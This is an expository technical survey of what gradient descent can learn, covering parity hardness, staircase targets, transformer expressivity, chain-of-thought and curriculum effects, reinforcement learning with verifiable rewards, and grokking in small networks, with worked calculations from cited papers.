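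A sharper version for parity covers any run with fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and a noise variance of at least 2^(−n/10), provided that the learning rate and the gradients are at most 2^(n/10). For large enough n, accuracy stays below 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). The step limit would be about 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits but only 8 for 30 bits, so the result does not explain the experimental failure on 30 bits. If noise this small were added to the labels instead, rounding would remove it and Gaussian elimination would still learn the parity. The noise prevents gradient descent from learning only because the gradient signal is even smaller.

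Abbe and Sandon's opposite result, for SGD with one example per step, relies on the fact that a gradient from one example contains a copy of that example. The gradient for a weight attached to input i is proportional to the value of input i, so the changes across a unit's incoming weights reproduce the input string. Averaging the gradient over a thousand strings leaves only a tally for each input position. Abbe and Sandon designed a network in which some weights act as memory and fixed subnetworks act as logic circuits. Each SGD step writes to the memory and leaves the circuits unchanged. As the examples arrive, the network carries out whatever learning algorithm the designer built into it.

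SGD makes no change when the network already predicts the label correctly, so the memory would otherwise record a biased selection of examples. The construction avoids this by feeding in extra random bits, although for parity it can simply store the examples with one of the two labels. The construction also tolerates an amount of noise that would make every SQ learner fail.

None of this helps an engineer who wants to train a network on parities, because the starting weights already contain the algorithm and SGD serves only as an inefficient way of writing to memory. Anyone who can build Gaussian elimination into a network can run it directly, and Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no practical reason to do otherwise. They also describe a version that emulates a general procedure for learning anything learnable within a set polynomial budget, so the specific algorithm need not be chosen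 in advance. A designer must still build a general-purpose computer into the starting weights, which random initialization will almost never produce.

The construction also depends on fine control of the weights. Another theorem shows that SGD with single examples fails on parities if the starting weights and the steps contain somewhat more noise, the steps are small, and small changes to the weights have limited effects. The universality result does establish that a proof of failure for single-example SGD must assume something about the starting weights.

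### Staircases

If starting weights are random and treat all input positions alike, the useful problem is to predict which targets SGD learns quickly. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose an answer for targets that depend on a small, fixed number of the d inputs. Consider two such targets on bits written as +1 or −1, where the learner does not know which three positions matter:

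x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The product x₁x₂x₃ alone is a parity of three bits. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but is much easier to learn. Before training, the gradient for the weights on k bits has a correlation of about d^(−(k−1)/2) with the product of those bits. For x₁x₂x₃ this is 1/d, or one thousandth when d is 1,000, and SGD has to find all three positions together. For x₁ alone the correlation does not shrink with d, so the network soon finds the first position. Once its hidden units respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ affects the gradient much as a single-bit term in x₂ would. The same then happens with x₃. A target whose terms each add at most one new variable in this way has the staircase property.

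The leap of a target measures how far it is from a staircase. It is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps and a total computing time of about d^max(L, 2) to learn a target with leap L, ignoring logarithmic factors. The computing time is larger than the number of steps because each step computes a gradient over d inputs for each unit.

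| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | d³ |

With 1,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors, the staircase takes about a thousand steps and the lone product about a million. The gap widens for longer products. The parity of ten bits has leap 10 and takes about d⁹ steps, but adding the product of its first five bits to the target reduces this to about d⁴. With 100 inputs, the number of steps falls from about 10¹⁸ to 10⁸.

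In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on inputs of d = 100 bits. The target was the sum of four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The network learned the terms in order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, and the test error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. Each plateau is a saddle, and its length grows with the number of new bits in the next term.

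Networks that change their internal features can learn staircases from fewer examples than methods that keep their features fixed. Kernel methods, which include the idealised lazy networks, need at least about d³ examples for both targets in the comparison, because that number depends on the size of the largest product, not on the terms that lead up to it. This fits the finding that deep networks learned Cagnetta and colleagues' artificial hierarchies only when training changed their features.

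The leap formula is still mostly a conjecture. The proof covers a restricted family of targets with Gaussian inputs, learned by two-layer networks with smooth activation functions whose layers are trained separately with modified gradient steps. Some targets with unusual coefficients are exceptions to the formula. The formula also assumes that SGD uses each example only once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples would reduce the number needed to about d^max(L/2, 1), which is d^1.5 for x₁x₂x₃. A more basic limitation is that the formula assumes the inputs are independent of one another. Pixels and words are not, so the leap of a real task is hard to define.

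### A single fixed parity

The failure theorems for random parities show that no single method succeeds on most parities in the class, but they do not show that any particular parity is hard. In the statistical query (SQ) model, no single function can be hard, because some learner outputs it without making any queries. The SQ theorems therefore do not explain why standard networks struggle with fixed parities such as the parity of all the bits, where there is no subset to find. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out this difficulty in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*.

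Gradient descent provably fails to learn any fixed parity on a large enough subset S of the bits when the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian starting weights, and random noise is added at each step. Unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponential in |S|, the size of the subset, the correlation between the trained network's output and the target stays below e^(−|S|/18). For a unit with random Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation between its on-off state and the parity is below 6e^(−|S|/4), or about 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 bits. This makes the gradient so small that training becomes a random walk. Good starting points exist, since a unit with equal weights on all the bits in S has a correlation of roughly 1/√|S| with their parity, but Gaussian draws almost never land near one.

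The theorem's conditions are far from everyday practice. The noise at each step is as large as the random starting weights, and the loss is linear. If the starting weights have standard deviation 1 and the network is just wide enough to represent the parity, the condition on |S| requires more than a thousand bits. The proof therefore doesn't cover the failures at 30 bits, though it gives a plausible mechanism for them.

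This failure depends on the Gaussian initialization. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity of all d bits perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. Each hidden unit's total then depends only on how many bits disagree in sign with their weights. Whether that number is odd or even gives the parity of the bits, up to a sign that is fixed for the unit. The hidden layer therefore encodes the parity before training, and training only has to combine the units' outputs. One full gradient step on the output weights is enough if there are about d⁴ hidden units, or about d² if the ReLU is capped at a maximum value.

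The advantage survives Gaussian noise added to the starting weights if the noise is at most of order 1/d, where d is the number of bits (about 0.01 for 100 bits). Noise of a large enough constant size destroys it, and Abbe and colleagues leave the range in between open. Whether gradient descent can easily learn the parity of all bits therefore depends on the starting weights. For the parity of a random subset of about half the bits, gradient descent fails from any starting weights that treat the input positions alike, as long as the batches are large and the gradients have limited precision.

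### Problems that are hard for every algorithm

Some of SGD's failures don't show a weakness in SGD, because other algorithms fail too. Suppose random noise flips each label of a parity with probability 1/4. Gaussian elimination adds labels together, which compounds the errors. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman) shows that a sum of s labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2)^(s+1). For 30 bits, elimination typically adds about 15 labels to find each bit of the answer, so each result is correct about 50.0015% of the time.

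Trying every subset of the input bits still works for noisy parity on 30 bits, but takes time 2ⁿ in general. Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that takes 2^O(n/log n) time and about as many examples, which is only slightly better than exponential. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm, and the problem is closely related to the long-standing problem of decoding random linear codes. When a network fails to learn noisy parity, every other known efficient method fails too. The same is true of the cryptographic functions used to rule out a general learner for small circuits.

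A task shows a weakness specific to SGD only if some other efficient method can learn it. Noiseless random parity meets this test, but Kearns found few other natural examples. Gaussian elimination learns parity because it uses exact algebra on individual examples, which most known learning algorithms do not depend on. The statistical query (SQ) limit therefore rules out little that known algorithms can learn. Programs it does not rule out can still be hard for gradient descent, since even polynomial growth such as d⁹ is impractical for modest d.

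Informal estimates of hardness can also be wrong because the network represents the problem in an unexpected way. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to memorise the edges of a large graph in which many separate paths lead out from one root. They also trained it on the complete paths to some of the endpoints. They then tested whether it could write out the path from the root to an endpoint whose full path it had never seen. The first step is the hardest because it seems to require tracing the whole path back from the endpoint. If the network stored the edges as a lookup table, learning to chain ℓ lookups without guidance on the intermediate steps should take time exponential in ℓ.

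The transformer succeeded even on very large graphs. Its internal representations of the nodes reflected their distances in the graph, including distances between nodes that never appeared together in training, so the task required something closer to a single comparison than a long chain of lookups. This does not contradict the theorems on parity, since the training data included every edge and the paths are not a large set of uncorrelated targets. The exponential estimate assumed a lookup table, but gradient descent found a different solution. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace a similar geometry in a much simpler model to a bias in how training fits the data, but they leave open why full-sized networks learn this geometry instead of a lookup table.

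## How worked steps, easier examples and rewards change what can be learned

The failure theorems for parity assume that each training example contains only an input and its final answer. Language models train on data that also includes many worked solutions and mixes easy problems with hard ones. They can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These differences affect both what a network can represent and what gradient descent can find.

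### What a single pass can compute

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. In each layer, all positions gather information from other positions at the same time, through a mechanism called attention. The number of layers doesn't depend on the input's length, so a longer input requires more parallel work but no more consecutive steps.

Complexity theory describes such limits with circuits of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, and each gate can have any number of inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer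 that answers in one pass, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that this class includes multiplication, division and sorting. It also includes parity.

Tracking a shuffle seems to need more depth. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the input lists rearrangements of them. We can find the final order by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 rearrangements and one more round each time the number doubles. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with gates of a few inputs each. David Barrington proved that the shuffle problem is among the hardest in this class. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰,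 though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track shuffles of every length in one pass. The limit matters less for inputs of moderate length, since 20 rounds of pairing cover about a million rearrangements.

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the text. To track the cups, the model can write down their order after each rearrangement, and each new line depends only on the previous line and the next rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate T steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. This result is about expressivity and leaves open whether training finds the right weights.

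### Learning from worked steps

Worked steps can help gradient descent even when the network doesn't need them to represent the answer, as with parity. Suppose the target is the parity of 15 unknown positions out of 30, and each training example also lists the running parity after each relevant bit. If the relevant bits begin 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities begin 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry after the first depends on only the entry before it and one input bit, so the network has to find one pair of positions at a time. There are fewer than a thousand possible pairs at any step, compared with about 155 million subsets of 15 positions. A batch of roughly a thousand examples is then enough for the useful part of the gradient to stand out from the sampling noise.

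Noam Wies and co-authors (2022) proved that a model trained on intermediate steps can learn some problems in polynomial time that would otherwise take exponential time. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer trained on such steps can learn the parity of an unknown subset of its input bits in a single gradient update. Eran Malach (2023) showed that even simple next-token predictors can learn to simulate any Turing machine from examples of its steps.

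But whoever writes out the running parities must already know which positions matter, and the learner gets this knowledge from the worked steps. These theorems show that gradient descent can learn to imitate a procedure step by step, which is much easier than discovering the procedure from its results.

The kind of feedback also matters. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer on functions that break down into a tree of two-input operations. If training always shows the network the correct earlier steps, it can learn all levels of the tree in a single gradient update. If the network must continue from its own earlier steps, labels for the upper levels are useless until the lower levels are right, so it learns one level per update. A checker can avoid this delay by judging each step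 given what the network wrote before it. When the target is a parity, a reward for the final answer alone carries almost no information about which parity it is.

The result depends partly on the network's wiring, which already restricts each level of the tree to input from the level below.

### Learning from easier examples

A network can learn a hard problem from easier versions of it instead of from written steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a task that combines facts in the input with facts the network has to learn. In the paper's everyday example, a reader learns from a text that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the reader must also know that a quarterback plays football, which isn't in the text.

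The formal version is called k-fold composition. A permutation of N elements sends each element to a different element. There are k hidden permutations π₁, …, πₖ, which are the same in every example and which the network must learn. Each input supplies k random permutations σ₁, …, σₖ and a starting element x, and the answer is

σₖ(πₖ(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …)).

In an example with k = 2 that starts from element 1, π₁ sends 1 to 3, σ₁ sends 3 to 2, π₂ leaves 2 where it is, and σ₂ sends 2 to 1, so the answer is 1.

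Wang and colleagues proved that log₂(k) + 1 layers are enough to represent the task when k is a power of two, so five layers are enough for a 16-fold composition. The first layer applies one hidden permutation and the visible one that follows it, for every stage and every possible starting element at once. The second layer joins neighbouring stages into two-fold compositions, and the third joins those into four-fold ones. To join two halves of a path, a layer looks up where the first half ends and copies the result of the second half from there.

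Learning the task from 16-fold examples alone is hard for a statistical query (SQ) learner, which receives only averages over the data. It needs at least N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as N^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. The reason is similar to the one for parity. A partly correct set of hidden permutations gives answers that are almost uncorrelated with the right ones, so the averages barely show whether the learner is getting closer. Yet about kN log N examples, or only about 130 for N = 5 and k = 16 (ignoring constants), contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations.

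With easier compositions added to the training data, learning no longer requires exponential resources. Wang and colleagues train the network in stages, starting with one-fold examples, whose answer is σᵢ(πᵢ(x)), then two-fold, four-fold and longer compositions. In the first stage, averaging over the random visible permutations cancels everything except the link from each element to its destination under the hidden permutation. One gradient step writes these links into the first layer's attention weights. In each later stage, the next layer only has to learn to join two results that the layer below already provides.

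The proof requires about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For N = 5, this compares with N^k as follows, taking the unknown constant in the exponent of the lower bound to be 1:

| k | With easier examples, k⁴N⁶ | With k-fold examples only, N^k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 32 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 64 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 5.4 × 10⁴⁴ |

The examples don't have to be in order of difficulty. If training mixes all the lengths from the start, the layers still learn in order, because a layer receives essentially no gradient until the layer below it has learned something. In one experiment, a standard transformer learned the four-fold task from 100,000 examples of one-, two- and four-fold compositions, but failed when it trained only on four-fold examples.

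The proof still relies on a favourable setting, since it fixes part of every layer to match the known solution and trains only the rest. The easier examples must also contain the same pieces as the harder ones. Single-stage examples expose each hidden permutation separately, as the low-order terms of a staircase expose the relevant bits of a parity. Easy problems built from other permutations would not help in this way.

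### When worked steps are rare

Writing out solutions to every problem is expensive, so developers also train models on their own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a solution, an automatic check accepts or rejects the final answer, and training makes solutions with accepted answers more probable. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the parity of 50 bits. In one set of training data, a quarter of the examples listed the running parities before the answer and the rest gave only the answer.

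After more than ten million examples of ordinary next-token training, the transformer still did no better than guessing when it always chose its most probable next token. A shallow transformer can average the bits and convert the average into "odd" or "even", so depth was not the obstacle. The network had also learned from the worked examples. When responses were sampled from the model's own probabilities, about a quarter were long and correct. The rest were short guesses that were right half of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 62.5%.

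Reinforcement learning then only had to make the long responses more common. Suppose a fraction p of responses are long. The check accepts all of these and half of the short ones, so the long fraction among accepted responses is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

If the model learns to match the accepted responses, the odds of a long response double with every round, and p rises from 25% to 40% and then to 57%. The long response becomes the most probable output when p passes one third. The first running parity is the first bit, so a short guess also matches it half of the time. After writing that bit, the model therefore continues with probability 2p/(1 + p), which is more than one half only if p is more than one third. Even from p = 1%, six rounds are enough to pass one third.

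In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after comparatively few further examples, and the responses grew from one token to fifty. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simpler model built from linear predictors. The total training this model needs is polynomial in the number of bits, as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare. The theorem uses a reward that checks the whole chain, although the transformers usually succeeded with a reward for the final answer alone.

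Reinforcement learning did not help when the model had never learned to write out the worked steps. On seven-digit multiplication, with worked steps in 10% of examples, ordinary training failed to teach the model to produce them, and reinforcement learning failed too. Reinforcement learning did help Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after the model had trained on solutions of which only 5% showed their working. It quickly reached the accuracy of the same model trained on full solutions, then improved further with solutions that no longer resembled the training examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect these solutions came from the model's original training.

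### When a reward can teach the steps

If the training data contain no demonstrations of the whole method, the model has to discover which steps lead to accepted answers. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed a model that already has a set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. They call these skills tasks. Whether training favours a task at a given step depends on its task-advantage ratio,

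ρ = P(answer accepted | the model chooses the task) / P(answer accepted | it chooses another task).

With training on accepted answers only, the expected change in the task's score is proportional to

P(task | accepted) × (1 − P(task)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The last factor determines whether training favours the task (ρ > 1) or suppresses it (ρ < 1). In the experiment with 50 bits, choosing a long response has a ratio of 2, because long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of bits, which is why the model could learn so quickly.

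In one of their examples of how training can go wrong, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then makes two choices, each also 1 or 2. The check accepts the choices 1, 1 after either prompt, but accepts 2, 2 only after prompt 1. Choosing 1 twice is therefore the correct composition, and choosing 2 twice succeeds half of the time.

Let p be the probability that the model chooses 1 at each step. If its first choice is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If its first choice is 2, it succeeds only when the second is also 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for choosing 1 is 2p/(1 − p), which is greater than 1 only if p is greater than one third. Two starting points on either side of that value give:

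| Initial p | Accepted at the start | Ratio for the correct choice | Accepted after long training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 34% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 34% | 1.33 | 100% |

The two models start with almost the same success rate but end up behaving in opposite ways. In the first model, the reward rises from 34% to 50% while the correct choice becomes steadily rarer. A rising reward therefore doesn't prove that a model is learning the right steps. The final values hold for very large batches, but Barzilai and colleagues found the same division at one third in experiments with batches of 256.

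Training provably succeeds if the correct task has a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step, for some α > 0, and every wrong task has a ratio below 1. Both conditions must hold for the initial model and for every model at least as likely as it is to choose each correct task. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and in proportion to 1 + 1/α. It also grows quickly if the initial model rarely chooses one of the correct tasks.

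The advantage need not shrink as solutions get longer. If each wrong step independently leaves an 80% chance of reaching an accepted answer, α is at least 0.25 however long the solution is. If mistakes are harder to recover from and leave a 50% chance, α is at least 1. For parity, the advantage is tiny. Suppose the model goes through d bits and decides at random whether to include each one. A correct decision about one bit helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are also correct, which has probability 1/2^(d−1). Otherwise the answer is right half the time. The ratio is therefore 1 + 1/2^(d−1), and for 30 bits the factor 1 + 1/α is about 540 million.

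Barzilai and colleagues expect most reasoning problems to be easier than parity, since a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a wrong step lowers that chance in a large language model. Their model also assumes that reinforcement learning doesn't change the underlying skills, so it can't be used to determine whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to deployed models.

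### Whether transformers only imitate compositional rules

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) argues that ordinary transformers can't learn compositional rules from data, even with chains of thought. The argument concerns sentences built from "true", "false", "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". A few rules fix the truth value of every such sentence, however deeply it is nested. Wei defines structural generalisation as evaluating all of these sentences correctly. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating nested logical formulas is among the hardest problems in NC¹.

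*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) supplies the other half of the argument. It proves that, under certain conditions, transformers with chains of thought reliably generalise to longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰. Wei concludes that, if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, a trained transformer has learned a "mirage", a different function that agrees with the rule over a finite range and departs from it on infinitely many deeper sentences. More data or a larger network would only widen that range. No benchmark could reveal the difference, since a TC⁰ circuit can store the answers to any finite test.

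The theorem is too weak to establish this conclusion because it is about an idealised learner, not gradient descent. The idealised learner picks a simple network that fits every example up to some length. The underlying theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting symbols, and guarantees that this learner eventually generalises on tasks that have a C-RASP program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) still found C-RASP to be a much better predictor than earlier complexity measures of which tasks real transformers extend to longer inputs.

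Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can write the chain of thought, using a fixed set of symbols, the problem is in TC⁰. So for problems outside TC⁰, generalisation fails for infinitely many training lengths if the test lengths grow in some particular way. They may have to grow very fast, so the result doesn't exclude a network that trains on length 30 and works at length 60 or 600. It also doesn't prove Wei's assumption that the function a network has learned is in TC⁰. A transformer that writes a chain of thought can compute functions outside TC⁰, and the theorem shows only that training isn't guaranteed to find the right one.

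The restriction to a fixed set of symbols is crucial, because Kraus and colleagues proved that the idealised learner can generalise on any Turing machine's computation if the set may grow with the problem. Transformers have trouble finding a particular place in a long text, so the researchers give each place its own label, called a signpost. Transformers also have trouble finding the latest of several values recorded for the same place, so the chain of thought records changes, such as "0 to 1", and the network counts them to recover the current value.

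Formatting chains of thought this way also helped transformers trained by ordinary gradient descent. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs up to length 30 and tested them on inputs up to length 60. On parity, recording changes gave reliable answers up to the full test length, while a plain chain of thought failed. On shuffles of five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and combining them with recorded changes improved it further. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, and doubling the length is a modest test of generality.

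Wei objects that an unlimited supply of signposts is incompatible with a finite set of rules. This is a fair point about the definition, but every real transformer reads a limited number of tokens, and Kraus and colleagues note that half that many signposts are enough to label every position.

Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent can use worked steps to teach a one-layer transformer to solve shuffle problems that are among the hardest in NC¹, which is further evidence against a general impossibility. When each step has to track one object's position, the network generalises only to a constant multiple of its training length, because many different shuffles move an object to the same place and this makes the network's attention less precise. Each round of training the network on its own longer solutions then doubles the length it can handle, up to a maximum. Kraus and colleagues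 point out that this theorem, too, needs a number of labels that grows with the problem, so the two results are consistent.

Wei is right that no finite test can prove that a system follows a rule at every depth. This is true of any system we can examine only through its answers, including a person. We trust a compiler at untested depths because we can read its source code. Wei mentions that recursion in natural language rarely goes deeper than five levels and that people struggle with three when one clause sits in the middle of another. Wei's standard deliberately concerns the rule itself, not human performance, but human answers would not demonstrate the ability by that standard either.

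A benchmark can still rule out simple memorisation. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are about 10⁶² series of 30 rearrangements, far too many for a network to store an answer for each. High accuracy on a random sample of these series is strong evidence that the network has some general method for inputs of that length. It is much weaker evidence that the method works on longer inputs.

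Wei's more useful point about benchmarks is that a higher score can show that a system works better without showing that it learned more. On SLOG, a 2023 test of unfamiliar sentence structures, transformers scored 40.6%, while a system that combined a network with hand-written rules scored 70.8%. The network in the combined system only had to learn where each rule applied, because its designers had supplied the rules for computing meanings.

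*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate, for every task with a C-RASP program, how long the training examples must be to guarantee generalisation. Bounds exist for restricted versions of C-RASP, but they grow exponentially with the size of the program. In practice, transformers often generalise from much shorter examples than these bounds require. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tries to explain this mismatch by measuring how far the examples can be compressed instead of how long they are. With this measure, the bound is polynomial.

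## Experiments with small networks trained on algorithms

Many theorems about length generalisation describe an idealised learner. To find out what ordinary training does, researchers train small networks on tasks with a known algorithm, and can sometimes work out from the weights which procedure a network uses.

### Sparse parities

A sparse parity depends on only a few of the input bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, labelled with the parity of two, three or four unknown positions. They drew fresh strings at every step, so the networks could not memorise a fixed training set. They tried 15 network designs, including networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 ReLU units, with three kinds of random starting weights, three loss functions and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples.

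Every combination passed a lenient test, which required that, with the best of four step sizes, at least five of 25 runs reach 100% accuracy on 8,192 new strings. All successes came within 100,000 steps. Transformers also passed, but only with batches of at least 16.

On these small problems, the number of training steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the statistical query (SQ) limit for sparse parities. Nothing in the network designs or starting weights favoured sparse parities over the roughly one billion other parities on 30 bits, so training adapted to the sparsity by itself. Training was still slow in absolute terms, since a program that knows k can try all 27,405 subsets of four positions.

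For most of a typical run, the loss hardly moved and accuracy stayed near 50%. Then the error fell quickly to zero. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that SGD was not wandering at random until it happened on the answer. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so a few lucky runs should finish almost at once, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on which examples SGD drew.

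The gradient in fact contains a weak signal from the start. Consider a single ReLU unit on 31 bits, written as +1 or −1, with all its weights equal to 1. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1, so the gradient entry for bit i depends on how the majority correlates with the label multiplied by bit i. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in that product and cancels, which leaves k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 bits. The majority correlates more weakly with longer products, so the relevant bits have larger gradient entries:

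| Relevant bits (k) | Entry for a relevant bit | Entry for an irrelevant bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |

A batch of a few hundred examples is enough to see the difference when k is 2, but it takes a few hundred thousand when k is 4. With smaller batches, the signal has to build up over many steps. Barak and colleagues tracked this build-up by recording the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew throughout the plateau and distinguished these runs from runs on random labels.

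They explain the sudden end of the plateau with an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums together. Each sum covers a separate block of inputs containing one relevant bit. The weight on a relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so growth is slow at first and then very fast. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight equals 1/(1 − t) at time t. If each block has 100 inputs, the relevant weights are only 5 after 80% of the training time, and the error is still about 47%. In the remaining 20%, these weights grow without limit and the error falls to zero.

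For ordinary two-layer networks, the theory is further from the experiments. The proof needs batches of about n^k examples and starting weights of +1 or −1, but in practice even one example per step was enough. In the experiments, the number of steps grew faster than the same power law on larger problems, and widening a network stopped helping beyond a certain size.

### Grokking and addition on a circle

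When Barak and colleagues reused a small set of training strings instead of drawing new ones, some networks fitted them early but learned the parity only much later. Alethea Power and co-authors had described this delayed generalisation in 2022, in networks trained on small arithmetic tables, and called it grokking.

Neel Nanda and co-authors (2023) worked out what happens inside a small transformer that groks addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did no better than guessing on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped to nearly 100%.

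By then the network was adding numbers by adding angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/P, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. A clock face, with P = 12 and k = 1, shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. To add them, the network combines their cosines and sines with two school identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

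sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of 2 o'clock, and 2 is the remainder when 9 + 5 is divided by 12. To turn the angle back into a number, the network scores each possible answer c as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), which is highest when c is correct.

With one frequency, the right answer beats its neighbours only narrowly, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. On the clock face, using k = 5 as well as k = 1 gives:

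| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The extra frequencies matter even more modulo 113, where a single frequency always gives some wrong answer a score above 0.998.

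Nanda and co-authors tested this account by ablation, removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing the few frequencies that the network relied on ruined its answers, while removing all the others improved them. This is much stronger evidence than a wave-like pattern in the weights alone, because such a pattern could be present without affecting the output.

The network changed its method mainly because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. At 0.1% per step, a weight that the gradient does not restore loses about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than one procedure that covers every pair, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the procedure. The training loss does not account for the change, since the memorised answers already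 fitted the training pairs.

The change was also less sudden than it looked. The trigonometric circuit formed gradually while accuracy on held-out pairs was still poor, and accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers. This explanation fits small networks that see the same few thousand examples over and over. It is much less clear how far it applies to large models, which see most of their data only a few times.

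### Reusing a learned procedure

A procedure is more useful if the network can apply it in a new context. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which variables could stand for numbers. In one example, b is 17 and the network must compute b + 19, which is 36. They left about 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers out of training in every form. If 1 + 3 was left out, so was c + 3 with c set to 1. They also kept certain variables from appearing first in a sum, and certain others from appearing last.

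The trained network got 99.4% of the missing additions right and 99.6% of the sums with a variable in a new position. The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of its assigned number, and copies the two terms of the sum to the position of the equals sign. The second layer matches the names and retrieves the numbers. A final block of units adds them using the same kind of waves as the network that adds modulo 113.

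Exoo and colleagues checked that this final block does the same job with and without variables. Its input was nearly identical whether a sum contained numbers or variables with the same values. When they isolated the relevant part of the network and fed it every pair of numbers directly, it got 99.94% of the answers right.

The reuse required training data that included at least about a quarter of all the number pairs, and about one sum with two variables for every five with none. So the network did not combine two separately learned skills without practice in combining them. The detailed analysis covers one training run, although the attention patterns were the same in others.

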